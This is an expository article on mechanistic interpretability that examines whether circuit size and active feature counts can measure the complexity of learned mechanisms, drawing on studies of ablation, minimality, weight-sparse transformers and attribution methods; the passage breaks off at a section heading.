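# Circuit size and active feature counts as measures of how complex a learned mechanism is

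## What is counted and why

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and traces its roots to studies of small networks in the 1980s. Researchers look for the parts of a network that produce a chosen behaviour, then switch parts off to check that they found the right ones. The resulting explanation is a list of parts, and the question here is whether the number of parts measures how complex the behaviour is.

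Such a measure would be useful because training seems to favour simple solutions. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but can behave differently on new inputs. Networks tend to learn the simpler functions, which researchers call simplicity bias. One explanation, which *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) credits to Pérez and colleagues (2019), is that many weight settings produce the same function, and the share of settings producing a given function shrinks exponentially as the function gets harder to describe. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make predictions from this bias by treating learning as a trade-off between the length of a hypothesis's description and the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. A crude shortcut gives the shorter total when there is little data, but with more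 data a complex feature starts to shorten the description of the data by more than it lengthens that of the hypothesis. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved between features as the theory predicts. The bias depends on the architecture, though, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks whose specialised activation functions bias them towards complexity instead.

A researcher who could rank candidate behaviours by simplicity could partly predict which one a network will learn. Some arguments about the goals that advanced AI systems would acquire need the same kind of ranking, but there is no agreed way to produce it. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) treats the meaning of "simple" for a neural function as an open problem, and notes that measures based on description length are universal in principle but hard to compute for a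 trained network. Counting a mechanism's parts is an obvious measure to try, if only because interpretability researchers already count them.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called its logit. The running example here comes from *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026). After "The keys on the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

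A transformer represents each token as a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several attention heads working in parallel, and one head might carry the information "plural" from "keys" to the end of the phrase. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time, using thousands of neurons. Each layer reads from a shared channel called the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) points out that the input to any layer is therefore the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, so each layer connects directly to every later one.

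This lets analysts draw the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A component is any part that the analyst treats as one unit, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. The choice of units is called the decomposition, and analysts make it before counting anything. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats each MLP block as one node and splits each attention head into four nodes, which gives Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, more than 79,000 edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the rest is switched off. Circuit size can mean the number of nodes or the number of edges, and researchers have to specify which they report, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

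To switch off, or ablate, a component, a researcher runs the network but overwrites the component's activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Kisako and colleagues use the value from a corrupted version of each sentence, here "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The choice of value can change which components belong in a circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing them with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values hardly vary from one question to the next. A researcher using zero-ablation would therefore count these neurons as part of the mechanism for naming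 capitals, while one using values from other questions would leave them out.

What remains after ablation gets a faithfulness score. For the running example, let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Kisako and colleagues compute, for each pair of sentences,

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of the corrupted run) / (m of the full model − m of the corrupted run)

and average the result. Suppose that the full model gives m = 4 on "The keys on the cabinet" and m = −3 on the corrupted twin, and that the circuit alone gives m = 3. Its faithfulness is 6/7, or about 0.86. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Scores above 1 are possible too, since a circuit may leave out components that push towards "is".

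Whether to count those opposing components depends on the purpose. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that strongly affects performance on the task, including those that harm it. The same behaviour in the same network can therefore have two legitimate circuit sizes.

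### Features and active feature counts

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, but they may not be the units in which the network computes. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

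x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and training pushes most of the f's to zero on any one input. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Barez and colleagues place the method in a sparse coding tradition going back to the 1990s, and date its use on models with billions of parameters to 2024. The active feature count, or L0, is the number of nonzero f's on an input, or its average over many inputs. If an SAE with 16,000 entries used 60 of them at the word "keys", the count there would be 60.

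The active feature count covers everything the SAE detects at one place in the network, while circuit size counts only the parts involved in one behaviour, across many places. Some of the 60 features might represent plurality, but others could represent metal objects or the start of a sentence and have nothing to do with choosing "are".

The sum also never matches x exactly, and the difference is called the unexplained residual (unrelated to the residual stream). This residual matters most when features become the nodes of a graph. Researchers often build such graphs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The resulting attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, how strongly features and input tokens influence each other and the final answer. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and each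 counts as one node regardless of how much computation it represents.

### Three measures of complexity

The size of a circuit in a trained network is easy to confuse with two older measures. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest description of a function in some fixed language. Circuit complexity comes from a branch of computer science that builds functions out of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that could compute a function, whether or not anyone has built that circuit.

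Circuit size and description length can disagree. A small circuit always gives a fairly short description, because one can list its gates and wires, but a function with a short description can require a huge circuit. One example is the first function from n bits to one bit, ordered by truth table, that no circuit with fewer than 2ⁿ/(2n) two-input gates can compute. A counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon shows that such a function exists for large n. This short definition specifies the function completely, yet computing it takes at least 2ⁿ/(2n) gates.

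*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) summarises work that treats transformers as Boolean circuits. One common idealisation of the transformer falls within AC⁰, the class of circuits whose depth stays constant and whose size grows only polynomially as the input gets longer. Other idealisations go beyond AC⁰ but stay within TC⁰, which adds gates that test whether enough of their inputs are true. These are limits on what a transformer could compute with any weights, not measures of how many heads a particular trained model uses to choose between "are" and "is".

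Interpretability research measures that last number, which can be far larger than the theoretical minimum because a network might compute the same thing twice or use an inefficient method. The inefficient method may be more relevant than the minimal one for predicting what training selects, since training has to find weights for the architecture it is given. But this requires the number to describe the network itself, which is also a problem.

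### Why a found circuit gives only an upper bound

If an analyst finds a faithful circuit of 400 edges for the running example, the smallest faithful circuit in that network has at most 400 edges. It could have as few as 40 without the analyst knowing.

A better search method can find a smaller circuit in the same model. Bhaskar and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using a standard test called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". Their method, Edge Pruning, learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, instead of scoring or removing edges one at a time. On a version of the test with many sentence templates, it found a circuit that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges.

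A toy example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how a search gets stuck. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Its output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of all six, so two identical nodes cancel out:

- v₁ computes x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

After the cancelling, the output is x₂, which v₁ alone can produce. A search that deletes one node at a time, keeping each deletion that leaves the output unchanged, misses this one-node circuit. It removes v₆ and then stops at five nodes, because deleting any one of them leaves another without the node it was paired with and so changes the output.

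Hadad and colleagues use the example to separate four meanings of "minimal". A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one node whose removal breaks it, as with their five-node circuit. It is locally minimal if removing any single node breaks it, as with v₁, v₂ and v₃. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of nodes breaks it, as with v₂ and v₄. Only cardinal minimality, the strictest meaning, requires the smallest faithful circuit, which is v₁. When a paper calls its circuit minimal, the word could have any of these meanings, which in this example give circuits of five, three, two and one nodes.

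The count also depends on what is treated as one unit. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a network in which one node does the whole task while two others always output −1 and +1. Removing either of those two makes the answer wrong, so all three nodes count as necessary when tested one at a time. If the two are merged into one node, it counts as unnecessary under the same test because their outputs cancel.

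The only sure way to find the smallest circuit is to try every subset, which is feasible only for very small groups. Gemma-2-2B has 79,000 edges, and the number of possible subsets has more than 23,000 digits. Yavuz tried every subset for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets. In one test, the model was given a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar", and Yavuz copied in activations from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". Patching all 12 neurons switched the answer in three different models. The smallest subset that did so had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. These are minimums only among the 12 neurons selected beforehand, and they count the neurons needed to change an answer, which is not quite the number needed to produce it. In many other riddles of the same kind, two subsets with no neuron in common each switched the answer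 alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar result from exhaustive searches of tiny networks trained on Boolean functions, where several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour. A behaviour may therefore have no unique circuit, though there is still a smallest size.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that in general no algorithm is likely to avoid trying every subset. They worked with multilayer perceptrons and measured circuit size in neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when it runs in isolation. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so they asked whether a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons exists.

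For a single given input, this question is NP-complete, which means that no fast general algorithm for it is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem moves to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still. Checking a proposed circuit then requires a search for a counterexample, whereas checking it on one input takes a single run of the network. This matters in practice because researchers test their circuits on samples. Hadad and colleagues found, in image models, that tiny changes to the input could break circuits that had looked faithful on the sampled points.

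Finding the minimum circuit size is still hard when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues show that the minimum is also hard to approximate under every scheme they considered, including one that only requires an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum.

A quasi-minimal circuit, the weakest of the four kinds above, can be found quickly, at least for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods are equipped to find this kind of circuit. Their example is ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023) that removes connections one by one as long as the behaviour barely changes. The circuits it finds can contain many parts that do nothing.

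These are worst-case results, and trained networks could be easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far points the other way. They also note that the single-input problem can be translated into a form that existing solvers often handle well. Their proofs concern perceptrons, but transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results are relevant to any search for neuron-level circuits in transformers. Comparing behaviours is difficult because the gap between the found size and the true minimum is unknown and may differ from one behaviour to the next. If one circuit has 300 edges and another has 500, the second mechanism may be larger, or the search may have ended further from the minimum.

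### Size at a tolerance

So far "faithful" has been a matter of yes or no. Real circuits are faithful to a degree, and a size means little until someone says how much error is acceptable. The size at a tolerance is the number of components in the smallest circuit whose error stays below a stated limit:

S(ε) = the minimum of |C| over all circuits C with error(C) ≤ ε

Here |C| is the number of nodes or edges, and the error could be the distance of the faithfulness score from 1. Sun similarly defines the goal of circuit discovery as finding a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a margin ε. Sun also warns that the circuits researchers find can be very sensitive to the margin and the performance metric.

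An invented example shows how much the limit can matter. Mechanism A has nine parts, which contribute 50, 20, 10, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 percent of a behaviour. Mechanism B has five, which contribute 22, 22, 22, 22 and 12 percent. If the contributions are additive, the smallest circuit is found by adding the largest parts first.

| Share of the behaviour required | Parts needed in A | Parts needed in B |
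|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 8 | 5 |

A is the smaller mechanism at 80 percent and B is smaller at 95 percent, although neither mechanism has changed between the rows. Whether A is really simpler depends on whether its long tail of small parts belongs to the mechanism, which we can't tell from the count.

One response is to use the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and compute the area under the curve or the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. This works well for comparing search methods, its intended purpose, because the ranking doesn't depend on a single threshold. As a measure of complexity, however, an average can hide how the ranking changes with tolerance. Averaged over all tolerances from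 0 to 100 percent, A needs 2.26 parts and B needs 2.80, so A appears simpler even though B needs fewer parts at some tolerances. Reporting sizes at several tolerances seems safer to me than any one summary number.

The effects of real components aren't strictly additive, either. In the XOR network, a node's value depends entirely on which other nodes are present. In Yavuz, the summed effects of individual neurons predicted the effects of subsets quite well, but overestimated them by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

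### Circuits whose size is set in advance

Many studies fix the size of the circuit instead of a tolerance. They rank the components by importance and keep the top K percent, or a set number, such as the top 200 in one of Sun's analyses. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness for circuits with 5 percent of the edges, alongside curves for other sizes. Fixing the size is a sensible way to test whether two tasks use the same parts of a network. But the size of such a circuit doesn't measure anything about the behaviour, because the analyst chose it. If an analyst keeps the three largest parts of mechanisms A and B, both circuits have three parts, even though they cover 80 percent of A's behaviour and 66 percent of B's.

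When circuit size is fixed, faithfulness is the informative measure, and it can vary widely. Kisako and colleagues extracted circuits for ten tasks from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, always keeping the top 2.5 percent of edges. The circuits' faithfulness on their own tasks ranged from 0.51, for both arithmetic written out in words and picking the first operation in an expression, to 1.60, for subject–verb agreement, the running example.

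They also tried a threshold, taking the smallest edge set with faithfulness above 0.85. Sizes obtained this way can at least differ between tasks because of the tasks themselves. But the agreement circuit passes the threshold at 1.60, even though it is further from the full model's behaviour than the circuits at 0.51, which fail it. If the aim is to reproduce what the model does, faithfulness needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

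The model also has to be able to do the task. Llama gets 96 percent of plain three-term arithmetic problems right but only 11.4 percent of grade-school word problems. Yet at 2.5 percent of edges, its circuit for the word problems reaches 0.92, while its circuit for the arithmetic reaches only 0.58. By the 0.85 threshold, the word problems would appear to need the smaller circuit. The circuit reproduces a difference between two logits whether or not the model has solved the problem.

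## Circuits in weight-sparse and dense transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 small tasks at the same fixed level of error. They used the number of edges in these circuits as their main measure of how interpretable a model is. They trained their models under a constraint meant to keep circuits small, and compared them with an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. The comparison shows how much circuit size can vary between models on the same task.

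### Training with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every residual channel (an entry of the residual stream vector). Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They let all the weights be nonzero at first and lowered the limit as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Having so few connections makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

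In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue some Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. In a third, the correct continuation depends on whether the variable "current" holds a set or a string.

The nodes are much smaller than the heads and MLP blocks of the previous section. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a layer's read from or write to a single residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of 3 nodes and 2 edges.

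To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive the node stays, and otherwise its activation is frozen at its average over the training text. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets the price of a node. Afterwards they look for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The result is an upper bound on S(ε), the size at a tolerance. The search also puts its price on nodes while the headline figure counts edges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning edges directly would be better.

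The reported circuit size is the geometric mean across tasks. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, this gives 100, while the ordinary average gives 370, so one very large circuit has less influence on the result. The geometric mean suits comparisons between models, but it hides the differences between tasks, which a measure of a behaviour's complexity would have to capture.

### Counting the network's own weights

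Weight-sparse transformers are about as favourable a setting for counting as there is. The units are the network's own weights, with no learned dictionary in between, so nothing is lost before counting. Zero weights have no effect on the computation, so leaving them out doesn't distort the count.

Dense models are messier, and an edge count in one can include many connections that serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's interpretability team, lists the direct effects of every token, position and learned feature on the others and on the output in a one-layer dense model with 2.9 million parameters. This gives about 331 million "virtual weights". Many are side effects of fitting so many connections into a few hundred residual channels. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes the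 ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights barely changed the model's loss, but the helpful ones among the rest still outnumbered the original parameters.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the surviving weights of a sparse model are individually meaningful. They deleted single MLP weights and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "after a speech verb". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. The rule also had to hold on ten fresh samples of text and apply to at most half of all positions.

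By this standard, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable explanation, as did 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on short stories. The rates were 1.5 percent in a dense version of the story model and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. Single weights are clearly better units of analysis in sparse models, but most of them still have no known role that a short rule can describe. An edge count gives these weights the same value as the explained ones.

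### A sixteen-fold difference on the same tasks

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that had the same pretraining loss and so predicted Python equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. The ratio was similar at every target loss, so it doesn't depend on setting the target to 0.15, unlike the ranking of mechanisms A and B in the previous section.

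They also varied the number of nonzero weights, from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total number of weights. With the total fixed, fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger total made the circuits smaller and the model better, since the same number of connections can then go in more places. Recording those places takes more bits, which an edge count doesn't include. Training for longer generally improved the model's predictions but made the circuits larger.

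Closing a string is the same task in both models, and both are about equally good at Python, so the 16-fold difference in circuit size can't be a property of the task. Circuit size depends on the network as well as the behaviour, so a claim that some behaviour "takes 500 edges" is incomplete unless it names the network. Counts could still be useful for ranking tasks if harder tasks had larger circuits in every network, but we can't tell from an average over 20 tasks whether the sparse and dense models would rank them in the same order.

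Part of the difference may also come from counting edges. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them. A network with one weight in ten has about 10, even if the same nodes do the same job. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found almost exactly this in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of a trained model's weights, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted the circuit behind each of 100 classes. The circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, close to the factors of 3.3 and 10 expected from removing weights evenly. They had slightly more nodes, at 15.6 to 15.9 percent of all nodes against 15.0 percent in the dense model.

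The OpenAI result isn't only an effect of this kind. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short stories and measured circuit size in nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun for a named character. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation around that constraint, whereas pruning a finished network only removes parts of an existing computation. That would explain both findings, but nobody can confirm it yet, because Zhang's models also differ from the others in working on images. Zhang proposes training the same image architecture with sparse weights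 from the start.

### Why the drawn circuits can't be ranked

Gao and colleagues drew some circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest closes strings. It relies on how an attention head selects what to copy. The head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at each position up to it, then copies values mostly from positions whose keys match the query.

In the first step, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer turn the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the mark is. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In the second step, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to that position.

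This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the drawing shows all of them. A connected graph of 12 nodes needs at least 11 edges, but the count of 9 includes only weights. It excludes the links formed when one layer writes to a residual channel and a later layer reads from it, because those links have no weight of their own.

Gao and colleagues judge bracket counting to be the more complex task. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head has a query of zero, so it attends evenly to the whole text and averages the detector's output. It writes this average to a residual channel as a rough measure of nesting depth. A second head turns the measure into a yes-or-no signal that is active only inside nested lists. The circuit as drawn has 7 nodes and 4 edges, so the more complex task would have the smaller circuit.

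But the drawing omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, along with 1,217 more edges. The layer 3 channels largely repeat and amplify the depth signal from layer 2, and performance suffers if the layer 7 neurons are simply removed. Gao and colleagues could leave both groups out only by rescaling two of the remaining signals to compensate, and they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. Merging duplicates makes sense in a drawing meant to explain an algorithm, but a measure of the network's mechanism would have to count them because the network still contains them.

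Gao and colleagues also count every edge touching the components they interpreted, including edges that the circuit does not use. They did this to judge how hard it would be to trace a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

| Task | Components interpreted | Edges drawn | All edges touching those components | Left out of the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 9 | 41 | nothing |
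| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 4 | 283 | 59 components with 1,217 edges |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | rough sketch only | 100 | partial explanation only |

The bracket-counting circuit is drawn with fewer edges than the string-closing circuit, which makes it look simpler, but its components touch about seven times as many edges, or 37 times as many with the omitted parts included. Neither count measures the size of the mechanism. The number of edges drawn depends on how much the analysts merged, and the number touched includes connections that serve other purposes, such as 32 of the 41 around the string-closing components. The two circuits also come from different networks. Gao and colleagues worked with two models, and the model card for *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* links the released one to bracket counting and variable tracking, which leaves string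 closing to the other.

The small diagram of the bracket circuit is still a good explanation because it predicts an error that the full model makes. If the model measures nesting depth by averaging over the text, a long list should dilute the depth signal, and the full model does start to close long nested lists with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found that similarly capable dense models make the same mistake, so sparse and dense models may share an algorithm even though their circuits differ greatly in size.

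Small counts from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small story-writing model with dense weights in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. They looked for the neurons behind single predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover 95 percent of the full model's probability, with a median of 12. The string-closing circuit also has 12 nodes, but the match is a coincidence. Korznikov and colleagues explain one prompt at a time and count only MLP neurons, leaving out the attention heads, which keep running.

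### Circuits that the search invents

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, partly because a node can carry information in how strongly it is active. To see how often this matters, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values. Many circuits still worked, but one node in the bracket counter has three meaningful levels, for outside a list, inside one and inside a nested one, and a node count treats it the same as a node with two. The tests were noisy, but models with fewer nonzero weights, which had smaller circuits, tended to do worse under the restriction. Some of the reduction in edges may therefore come from putting more information in each activation.

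Freezing nodes at their average is another weakness. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other, random text, but in early trials this test was much harder to pass. A test using values from a paired prompt, as in the "keys on the cabinet" example, was easier to pass but missed parts of the circuit. Both prompts in a variable-tracking pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them never disturbs the part of the network that copies the name. The search then leaves that part out, which makes the circuit look smaller than it should.

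Drori found more serious problems. One experiment used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the "right" word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but a method that finds a compact circuit for a behaviour the model has no reason to have must be partly building circuits, not just finding them.

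Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the first person's gender. The training examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could predict the word either from the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the full model gets 81 percent of such cases right, so it can't be relying on the second. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits got the same-gender cases almost entirely wrong, which shows that they used the wrong mechanism even though their size and loss were right.

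Pruning settings affect circuit size about as much as weight sparsity does. Drori found a circuit of about 10 nodes for the pronoun task by setting removed nodes to zero, and reports that freezing them at their average value instead takes about 100. Normalisation, which rescales activations before each layer, also makes circuits smaller. Removing most nodes leaves the activations small, so the rescaling amplifies what remains and fewer nodes are needed. When Drori held the scales at the full model's values, circuits became much larger.

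This could also distort the comparison between sparse and dense models. Zhang found that when rescaling was not limited, circuits from the dense image model lost far more accuracy in reproducing their model than circuits from the 90-percent-pruned models, which can make the pruned circuits look smaller. Drori's results are a problem for the search, not for sparse training, and Drori recommends rechecking the main result with a search that finds faithful circuits. Until someone does, there is better evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits than that the difference is sixteen-fold.

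### Bringing sparsity to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues report that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Researchers will therefore learn little about large models from such counts unless they can extend the counts to dense networks.

Gao and colleagues tried to relate a dense model's computations to those of a sparse model trained to match it. They used bridges, which are small learned maps between the two models' activations. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder back, and there is one before each attention layer and each MLP block. Training rewards accuracy when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a test on string closing, they shifted the sparse model's channel for quotation mark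 type from "double" towards "single" and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results link individual nodes in the sparse model to directions in the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model's mechanism has the same number of parts.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the weights of a dense model instead of training a second, sparse one. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then retrained the nonzero values to undo the accumulated error. This retraining might also have changed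 the mechanisms somewhat. The resulting model predicted text as well as a model trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and needed less than 1 percent as much training text.

Circuits in the two models were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuit's size means little there. The sparse-trained model was also only mildly sparse, with about 68 percent of its weights at zero, compared with 99.9 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models.

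Yan and colleagues also checked whether the savings came just from splitting a matrix in two. For one matrix in GPT-2 Small, they made two other factorisations that reproduce it exactly but contain few zeros. Both needed more edges than the sparse version to preserve the same behaviour, although the model's computation had not changed.

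## One grammar task counted in different units

Yan and colleagues changed the units inside a single matrix, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) compared units across a whole model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the subject–verb agreement task from the running example. With the same model and task, circuits in one kind of unit were about 100 times smaller than circuits in another.

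### The agreement test

The benchmark has four sentence templates, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted from an older dataset.

| Template | Example | Right verb | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject alone | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
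| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

As before, every sentence has a counterfactual twin whose subject has the opposite number. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. Their metric, m, is again the right verb's logit minus the other form's. They ablated components by setting them to their average over the dataset. Their faithfulness formula is the earlier one with m(∅), the value of m with every component ablated, in place of m of the corrupted run. They also measured completeness:

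completeness = (m of the model without the circuit − m(∅)) / (m of the full model − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Completeness is useful for detecting duplicates. If a network does the same job in two places, a circuit containing only one of them can be faithful, but ablating it leaves the other working, so completeness stays high.

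Circuit size here means the number of nodes, and a unit counts as a separate node at each token position where it matters. In a 500-node circuit for the prepositional template, one neuron in layer 19 that responds to plural subjects counts as three nodes because it appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

### How attribution affects circuit size

Ablating hundreds of thousands of units one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's effect from gradients. They kept the k units with the highest scores and plotted faithfulness and completeness for many values of k. Inaccurate estimates make circuits larger, because useless units rank above useful ones and a larger k is needed to include the useful ones.

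The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the slope of m at the original activation. This fails when the slope varies along the way. Suppose that m rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. If the activation is 0 in the counterfactual sentence and 5 in the original, its true effect is 1, but the slope at 5 is 0, and so is the estimate. Integrated gradients (IG) uses the average slope between the two values:

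IG score = (a − a′) × average slope of m between a′ and a

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first fifth of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 0.2, which gives the right answer, 5 × 0.2 = 1. Arora and colleagues estimated the average from ten points, which took ten backward passes through the model.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. The method takes the slope in a simplified copy of the model that holds attention patterns, normalisation scales and the curved part of each activation function constant at their values for that sentence. Neurons in Llama also multiply two signals together. If a neuron computes u × v with u = 3 and v = 4, each signal times its slope gives 12, so the two scores add up to 24, twice the neuron's output. RelP corrects for this by halving each score.

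Attribution methods can differ greatly in accuracy. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with the effects of actually patching each component, compared with 0.956 for RelP. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to rank the units, and they tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

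### A hundredfold difference inside the MLP blocks

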